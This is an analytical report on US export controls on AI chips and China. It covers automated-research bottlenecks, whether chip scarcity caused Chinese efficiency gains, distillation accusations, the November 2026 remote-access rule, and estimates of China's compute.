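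A shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the loop. If more capable models and experiments are strong complements, each improvement in the models adds less to research when the number of experiments stays the same. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and research compute is fixed, total research effort has a ceiling, however many automated researchers there are. Progress could still accelerate if each discovery made the next one sufficiently easier, but then human researchers alone would have been enough to start the process, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

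Automated researchers might also run out of easy improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contestants, whose labour METR valued at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, kept finding improvements for longer. The speedrun is one narrow task, and the result for the agents comes from a single run.

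*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can provide. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of automated labour. An acceleration with fixed compute and staff therefore needs rapid progress in both.

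Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and this return must exceed 1. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5× a year, and research staff has grown about 2.4× a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort brings slightly more than a doubling of efficiency.

He derives the return on capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

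Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. He is more confident in the finding that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The lowest estimate of efficiency growth he uses counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it would reduce the return on efficiency to about 0.1.

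Tadepalli's model includes only the compute for running automated researchers. It leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49% therefore applies only if a lack of compute for experiments doesn't slow the research, which is less likely when chips are scarce.

The table shows how automation might affect a laboratory with few chips by comparing it with a rival that has ten times as many. It lists how many times more research effort the rival can produce, calculated using the production function from the earlier section on substitution, with equal weights for compute and labour.

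| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal human staff | 2.3× | 5.5× |
| 100 times the labour for both, using no chips | 1.1× | 9.9× |
| Automated labour in proportion to each laboratory's chips | 10× | 10× |

If automated researchers needed no chips, their ability to make up for scarce compute would depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. At an elasticity of 2, abundant labour would almost make up for the missing compute. At 0.5, the laboratory with more chips would gain far more from the extra labour, because labour could contribute more with more compute for experiments.

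Real automated researchers need chips. Once they do nearly all the work, the smaller laboratory has a tenth of the rival's labour as well as a tenth of its experiments, so its research effort is a tenth of the rival's, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. Hiring people, which requires no chips, no longer gives it an advantage. Both laboratories may progress faster than before, but their relative progress depends more on hardware.

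Ten times the research effort may not produce ten times the discoveries, because parallel researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of research effort, a laboratory with ten times the effort of another progresses about 3.2 times as fast. The smaller laboratory could also use its automated researchers for work that needs few large training runs. Anson Ho suggests, though he isn't sure, that training compute might limit work on better data, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning, less than it limits work on new model designs. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods for large models because compute kept growing, and that they might look for methods that suit small training runs if compute stayed scarce.

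The type of chip also matters. A laboratory with many chips like the H20, which generate text quickly but do arithmetic slowly, could run many automated researchers but would have little compute for their experiments. How much the extra researchers helped would then depend on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If that elasticity is low, most of them would be waiting for results.

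## Whether chip shortages caused the efficiency gains

Chinese laboratories developed and published many of the best-known methods for saving compute while the United States was restricting their supply of chips. Some commentators conclude that the restrictions backfired. This conclusion rests on three claims: Chinese developers became more efficient, the export controls caused this, and the extra efficiency was worth more than the lost chips.

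If Chinese developers now need less compute for a given capability, they have become more efficient. Showing that the controls caused this also requires estimating how efficient the same developers would have become with all the chips they wanted. Only the extra efficiency due to the controls counts towards making up for the lost chips.

Suppose that with unrestricted access to chips, a laboratory would have had 10 units of compute and tripled its efficiency in a year, giving it 30 units of effective compute. Under the controls it gets 4 units, and the shortage leads it to quadruple its efficiency, giving it 16 units of effective compute. The controls made the laboratory more efficient but left it with little more than half the effective compute it would otherwise have had. To reach 30 units, it would have had to raise its efficiency 7.5-fold.

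### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Shortly before DeepSeek-V3 appeared, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) set out a detailed case against the export controls in *Whack-a-Chip*. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active parameters that Tencent released in November 2024. They describe it as the largest open model of its type and among the best. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20s, the slower chips that Nvidia could still sell to China.

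Gupta and colleagues also examined how much one can tell about the chips from the training code alone. The code uses Nvidia's communication library, which doesn't work on AMD's chips. It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported since the A100 generation. It also lets chips read one another's memory directly across servers, a feature Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. The A100, the H100, the H20 and a few others fit all three clues, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is the company's own statement. Tencent also had other chips, since it named the A100 in the documentation for an image model earlier that year.

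According to the paper, several techniques besides mixture of experts made the training possible. They include bfloat16, which makes training up to 2.5 times as fast as it is with 32-bit numbers; ZeRO, which Microsoft's DeepSpeed software uses to divide the training memory among many chips; and direct memory access, which speeds up the traffic between chips.

A developer with H100s would have used the same techniques. Google introduced bfloat16 in 2019 and Microsoft published ZeRO in 2020, both before the first chip controls of October 2022. Gupta and colleagues themselves call bfloat16 the de facto standard and note that American university laboratories rely on similar methods because they can't get enough good chips either. Tencent's use of these techniques shows that it knew the field well, but not that the controls led to a new method.

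The techniques also do not remove the H20's disadvantage. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, training Hunyuan-Large on each trillion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 220,000 chip hours on H100s and 1.46 million on H20s. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure from the trade press, but the H20's dense peak speed is 15% of the H100's. The paper therefore greatly understates how many extra chips or months Tencent needed.

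Tencent also benefited from the H20's larger memory. The chip has 96 GB, compared with 80 GB in the usual H100, so the 560 GB needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model fits on six H20s instead of seven H100s. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent could do without gradient accumulation, a technique in which a chip without enough memory for a large batch processes it in smaller portions. They suggest that Chinese buyers had an advantage over Americans who could get only older A100s.

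*Whack-a-Chip* is good evidence that a company with enough H20s can train a strong model. It doesn't compare Tencent with a similar company that had unrestricted access to chips, so it can't show how much of Tencent's efficiency was due to export controls.

### What Chinese developers say about scarcity

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*.

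Other parts of the interview fit less well with the idea that the shortage drove the research. Liang said multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for compressing the KV cache, began when a young researcher reviewed the main trends in attention and decided to design an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang also said anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval, which would be hard to allow in a severe shortage.

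He estimated that even the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to data. If he was right, Chinese developers were still less efficient than their rivals 21 months after the first controls, and some of their later progress was catching up.

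At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that a poor lab has to tune its algorithms and computing infrastructure together, while a rich one has little incentive to do so. But he also described how scarcity holds research back. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying that delivering existing products takes up most of his side's compute, while US companies devote a huge amount of theirs to next-generation research. His team tested ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter model because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

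Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent who had worked at OpenAI, told the same summit that once an approach has been shown to work, Chinese teams can improve on it with very few chips. He said they are less willing to try unproven ideas because of the economic environment and culture. On this account, chip scarcity may encourage developers to refine known methods but not to invent new ones.

A later statement attributed to Liang supports the theory of induced innovation more directly. The Low Down (2026) published a translated transcript said to come from his meeting with investors in May 2026. In it, he says American companies haven't learned to keep costs low because they don't have to. Liang hasn't confirmed the transcript, and Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg hadn't verified it. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek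 Thesis*, Liang also says in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek can obtain some chips the rules prohibit. If so, its shortage was milder than the rules alone would suggest.

These statements make it likely that scarcity influenced what some developers worked on. They can't show how much scarcity improved efficiency, because the developers don't know what they would have found with more chips. DeepSeek doesn't even have earlier years to compare against, since Liang founded the company in 2023, after the controls began.

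### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei argued that export controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He wasn't a neutral observer, because he runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and had been calling for stricter controls. But he gave enough figures for readers to check part of his reasoning.

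Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4 each year. A Chinese model that matched US models from about a year earlier should then cost a quarter to a third as much. He judges that DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models, by about as much as halving the compute would explain, so it should have cost roughly an eighth as much. He concludes that V3 was on the existing trend at best.

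The comparison depends on what Anthropic paid to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei says only that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He also says Anthropic trained it 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. At 4× a year, that interval accounts for a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the adjustment for quality. The V3 run cost $5.6 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million.

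The result also depends on the assumed trend. At 2× a year, the break-even cost for Sonnet falls to between $17 million and $20 million, so DeepSeek would probably have done better than expected. Published estimates of algorithmic progress span a much wider range. Amodei's calculation shows that ordinary progress could explain V3, but it doesn't rule out that the controls also had an effect.

Amodei also argues that DeepSeek wasn't especially short of chips. According to press reports, it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He couldn't confirm that number, but guesses it was a third to a half of what the major US companies had. If the reports are right, V3 is weak evidence of how a laboratory responds to a severe shortage.

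Laboratories with ample chips were also becoming more efficient. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the compute needed may have fallen by less. The fivefold difference in training compute between GPT-5 and Grok 4 shows that developers can differ greatly in efficiency even when neither faces export controls.

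Epoch AI thinks laboratories with little compute may have an advantage. Their training runs are small, so they lose less when an experiment fails and may take more risks, while large companies stick to methods they trust. But Epoch AI also notes that transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide how developers use compute, and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. It thinks the laboratories with the most compute are more likely to find new methods faster.

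Even a careful comparison between US and Chinese laboratories could understate the effect of the export controls. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so if a shortage led it to invent something useful, American companies could adopt it. Both groups would then become more efficient, and the difference between them would be smaller than the effect of the shortage.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation may also explain why Chinese developers needed less compute. In its original form, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that follows. Outside developers usually see only the text of a commercial model's answers, so they train on that instead.

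Distillation saves compute because the teacher's developer has already used the compute needed for much of the learning. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts has to generate about a hundred answers to get one success to learn from. A student can instead learn directly from the teacher's worked solution.

An early example is DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face released in 2019. It had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tests. Epoch AI gives a newer example, in which DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller Qwen models:

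| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses more than half of it on the other two tests. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 22 days on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. This excludes the compute for generating the answers and for pre-training the student.

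Distillation saves less compute when the goal is a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only one of its methods. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a laboratory needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. To build a model that reasons well in many settings, a developer still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

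American companies say that Chinese laboratories have used this shortcut on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. It made another against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

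In a September 2026 advisory, the FBI and two other US agencies also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling US models, in activity dating back to at least late 2024, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. The four companies didn't immediately respond. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry called them groundless, but added that distillation is a common practice that US companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the idea that distillation explains their progress.

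The number of exchanges gives a sense of scale, though it doesn't measure how much compute anyone saved. Anthropic attributes about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, and Epoch AI thinks those 13 million could have yielded 100 billion tokens. At the same length per exchange, the other 3 million would have given DeepSeek and Moonshot about 23 billion tokens between them. That is less than 0.1% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Flash, but several times the amount that can be enough to distil R1. If the accusation is accurate, Claude's answers could have made a real difference in post-training.

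Distillation can help explain why a model scores well for its training compute, but not DeepSeek's smaller KV cache or faster communication between chips, which come from changes to the model's design and software that outsiders can inspect. A shortage of chips also gives a developer a stronger reason to distil, so export controls may have caused some of the distillation. But saving compute this way depends on a rival having enough chips to train the teacher model and letting others use it.

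### Comparing AI with other restricted goods

Economists have found that an export restriction can redirect research in other industries. A 2025 working paper by Laura Alfaro and co-authors studied China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, batteries and electronics. It used data on patents, productivity and trade to compare industries that depend heavily on these metals with industries that don't. After the restrictions began, innovation and exports outside China increased in the dependent industries. The study also found that rare earths are hard to replace with other inputs, and Acemoglu's theory predicts that when a scarce input is hard to replace, research will go into making it more productive.

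The result makes it more plausible that chip controls had a similar effect. But AI researchers need chips for their experiments, whereas a company can look for ways to use less of a rare metal without consuming much of it.

Neither the rare-earth study nor the evidence from Tencent, DeepSeek and Anthropic isolates the effect of chip controls on AI efficiency. To measure it, a researcher could compare laboratories that bought many chips before October 2022 with similar ones that didn't, and track how much compute each needed to reach the same capability. But companies keep most of those figures secret, and there are few laboratories to compare. Chinese companies' patents and research spending are easier to count, but a laboratory can file more patents and spend more on research without saving any compute.

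Gupta and colleagues propose a different experiment, in which the US government trains models on restricted hardware to find out what a rival could achieve with it. This would show how much efficiency can improve on a given set of chips, but not whether the chip shortage caused the improvement.

### Whether the gains made up for the lost chips

Suppose, as a rough check, that Chinese developers have closed the entire fourfold efficiency gap Liang estimated in 2024, and would have closed none of it without the controls. Even on these generous assumptions, the gain outweighs the loss only if the controls cut their compute by less than a factor of four. At the Beijing summit, Lin put total US compute at 10 to 100 times China's. The controls probably account for only part of that difference, since US companies also have more money to spend on chips, but nobody has established how much.

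The performance of Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. Many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That lag is small for developers with so much less compute, but it might have been smaller without the controls.

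Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation at about the same time. A growing lag would suggest that Chinese efficiency had depended partly on foreign chips or models, but it wouldn't show which mattered more.

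Adapting to the shortage also takes up researchers' time. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which followed a visit to an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describes how Chinese laboratories had reorganised their work around scarce compute. Graylin counts the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as one of the drawbacks. Much of this work only brings a model up to the speed it would already have had on Nvidia's chips, and the engineers who do it could otherwise have been looking for better algorithms.

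## What export controls on AI chips still restrict

Export controls can limit which chips a Chinese company may import, own, rent or have made for it, and US rules have covered these activities at different times. Renting remained largely unrestricted until November 2026. Much of the evidence on how well Chinese developers cope with the controls therefore comes from years when many of them could still use advanced Nvidia chips abroad.

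### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, they also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers and certain Chinese chip factories, stopped Americans from supporting factories that make advanced chips, and applied to more products made outside the United States. BIS later said the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage".

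Nvidia's H800 stayed within the 2022 limits because of its slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS dropped the condition on link speed, so high processing performance was now enough to require a licence and slower links no longer exempted the H800. BIS also added a limit on performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Exporters now needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it had a Chinese headquarters or parent, and BIS would normally refuse applications for China.

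It remained unclear whether the export controls applied to renting access to chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any product, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres that served customers in China, though smugglers probably took some of the chips to China.

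In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of some models' parameters. Later that year, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the controls. It took effect on 15 January 2026 and made it possible to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it is far better for training than the H20. To qualify, the exports must not take factory capacity away from American customers, the recipient must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

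Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres this way. In 2026 China restricted imports of the chip more tightly than the United States restricted its export. The Chinese government has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, according to the Hindustan Times. Reports in August 2026 said the government might relent, but TrendForce (2026) still called successful deliveries highly uncertain.

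### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026. By August, BIS was examining how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice. The government eventually acted by regulation.

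*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security statement dated 15 November, says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

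The main provision requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight). An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 300 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one.

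At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months and V4-Pro in a little over a year. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips to run many experiments, or to train a model that would have been strong in 2024. It would need a provider with a licence to train a new flagship model at the usual pace.

Exporters have to identify a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't name them, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. A foreign company that trains models for a Chinese company, or supplies it with models, also counts. Providers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence for chips already installed, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027.

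The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American or pre-approved parties. It makes it harder for factories abroad to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule exempts computing power that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of this work is recommendation, the rule will not cover a large part of the rented supply. For now, it also does not cover data centres inside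 the United States.

WilmerHale questions the legal basis. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate this kind of service. Opponents could cite that support in court. BIS now also says that its 2023 rule already covered chips that a Chinese company bought for use abroad, or whose computing power it mainly used, and that companies that read the rule differently should report themselves. The *National Law Review* article calls this a retroactive ban on a business that many companies had thought legal.

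### Where China's computing power comes from

Researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing their combined peak speed by that of one H100. This measure doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so it understates the usefulness of chips like the H20 that are better at producing text than at training.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, the Hindustan Times reports. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them rented. Before the new rule, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million rented, which would have raised the rented share from about 22% to 32%.

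Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provide further estimates. The "implied" totals in the table are calculated from the shares each source gives.

| Estimate | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 | 1.0 million, nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 (implied) | 1.2 million, about a fifth | Not given |
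| ChinaTalk, separate estimate | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | Not given | Not given |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 (implied) | Not given | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6), about a third |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times and the supply is growing quickly. The sources also have to estimate quantities that the parties involved want to hide. ChinaTalk describes its November figures as illustrative, and its previous estimate of the rented share, from April, was more than a third.

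Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than most of China's domestic chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents are about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count, and most of their tenants are probably Chinese.

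China still depends on foreign suppliers for new chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). For 2026, IFP assumes 276,000, or 4% of planned US production. IFP's figure appears to be in equivalents of Nvidia's newer B300, because Feith, arguing for the controls in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, gives IFP's figure for that production as 6.89 million B300-equivalents. He puts Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000. On these figures, China would get more computing power in 2026 from smuggling than from Huawei, its main domestic supplier.

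A data centre can end a rental contract, but smuggled chips already in China keep running, so better policing only slows the growth in their number. If Chinese developers lost all the rented chips, a third of what they can use for advanced training, they would need methods 1.5 times as efficient to recover their previous effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, that would take about four and a half months. Their American rivals would normally make the same progress in that time, so the gap would stay wider than it was before the loss.

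### How leakage obscures the effect

A Chinese laboratory that releases a strong model may have found methods that made up for missing chips, or it may have had the chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of having used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, those models are much weaker evidence for the power of efficient algorithms than they seemed.

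Uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to change estimates of China's efficiency. Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. China's total would then be about 1.5 million at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and 2.8 million at the high end. Dividing the performance of Chinese models by the available computing power would give an efficiency almost twice as high with the lower total as with the higher one.

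Trade statistics only slightly narrow the estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for 80,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. But some of the difference may arise because the two countries classify goods or record their origin differently. The comparison also misses any chips that smugglers hide from customs in both countries.

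Leakage also doesn't prove that the controls fail. A smuggled chip costs more and comes without the manufacturer's support. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled within a few months. Chinese companies would also have bought far more chips if they could. According to ChinaTalk, a House of Representatives disclosure in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented and overseas supply, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

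Even so, no one can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have today without controls. People will call the policy a failure if they compare the actual number with zero, but a success if they compare it with the orders that BIS rejected.

### Why a small lag can hide a large shortage

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about 16-fold. ServerNews attributes the same two figures to IFP, so the two reports probably aren't independent. Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 is shorter, at four months, but it includes open models from other countries and leaves out any closed Chinese ones.

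A lag of six and a half months is surprisingly short for a 16-fold difference. If Chinese developers caught up only by waiting until the same result took one-sixteenth of the compute, the compute needed would have to fall about 170-fold a year. Scher's median estimate for catch-up progress was 16× a year. At that rate, the lag corresponds to a difference of about 4.5-fold in training compute. The largest Chinese training runs are therefore probably much closer in size to American ones than the national totals are, unless distillation or unusually good methods explain the rest of the catch-up.

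A laboratory with few chips can still train a large flagship model by using a larger share of them for it. V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken 10,000 H100s about four weeks at 40% utilisation, and 10,000 is 0.2% of IFP's total for China. A country with 16 times as many chips can use the extra ones to train more models, test more ideas and serve more people, instead of making its largest training run 16 times larger.

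The number of chips needed to serve a model grows in proportion to how much people use it. Suppose 10 million people each have an AI agent that writes a million tokens a day. At the 1,850 tokens per second that DeepSeek reported for each of its H800s, this would take about 63,000 chips running around the clock, not counting those needed to process prompts. For 100 million people, it would take about 630,000. Distilling a rival's model reduces the compute needed for training, but the developer still needs chips to serve its users.

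Shortages have appeared first in these less visible uses. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 and apologised in October for limiting use of an updated version, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the newspaper that research and new releases had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing capacity. Benchmark scores don't directly reflect these problems, and slower research might take a year or two to lengthen the lag.

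American export controls are only one cause of the shortage. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Chan also cites the weaker performance and limited supply of domestic chips, and much less access to capital. Limited capital is a substantial problem for the start-ups. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

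### What Chinese companies say about the new rule

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts after the rule came out that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Both men have reasons to prepare investors for bad news, but neither claimed that better algorithms would make up for the loss.

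The large companies have some protection from the controls. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled many advanced Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best domestic ones. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, calls stalling "an existential risk" for them.

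In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". He said this five months before the United States restricted renting, when Chinese laboratories also had easier access to American models for distillation.

Suppliers reacted within weeks. Banks began reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, according to a person familiar with the matter. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle had cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. China's Ministry of Commerce called the new rules an abuse of export controls.

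### The arguments for and against strict controls

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, argues that China should keep relying on American technology instead of developing its own chips outside US control. In this view, as long as Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia, the United States keeps its influence and Chinese chipmakers lose customers whose money and experience would help them improve. Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the sales. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over chips diverted to China, though ChinaTalk reports that the board later reinstated him under pressure from Trump.

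Supporters of controls reply that China has already decided to become independent. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says the country's leaders intend to steal the technology, build it, or both. The blocked H200 imports support him, since the United States had offered the chip and the Chinese government would not let companies depend on it. But the companies still wanted American chips, as the applications from ByteDance and Alibaba show. The Chinese government will largely decide whether they stay dependent.

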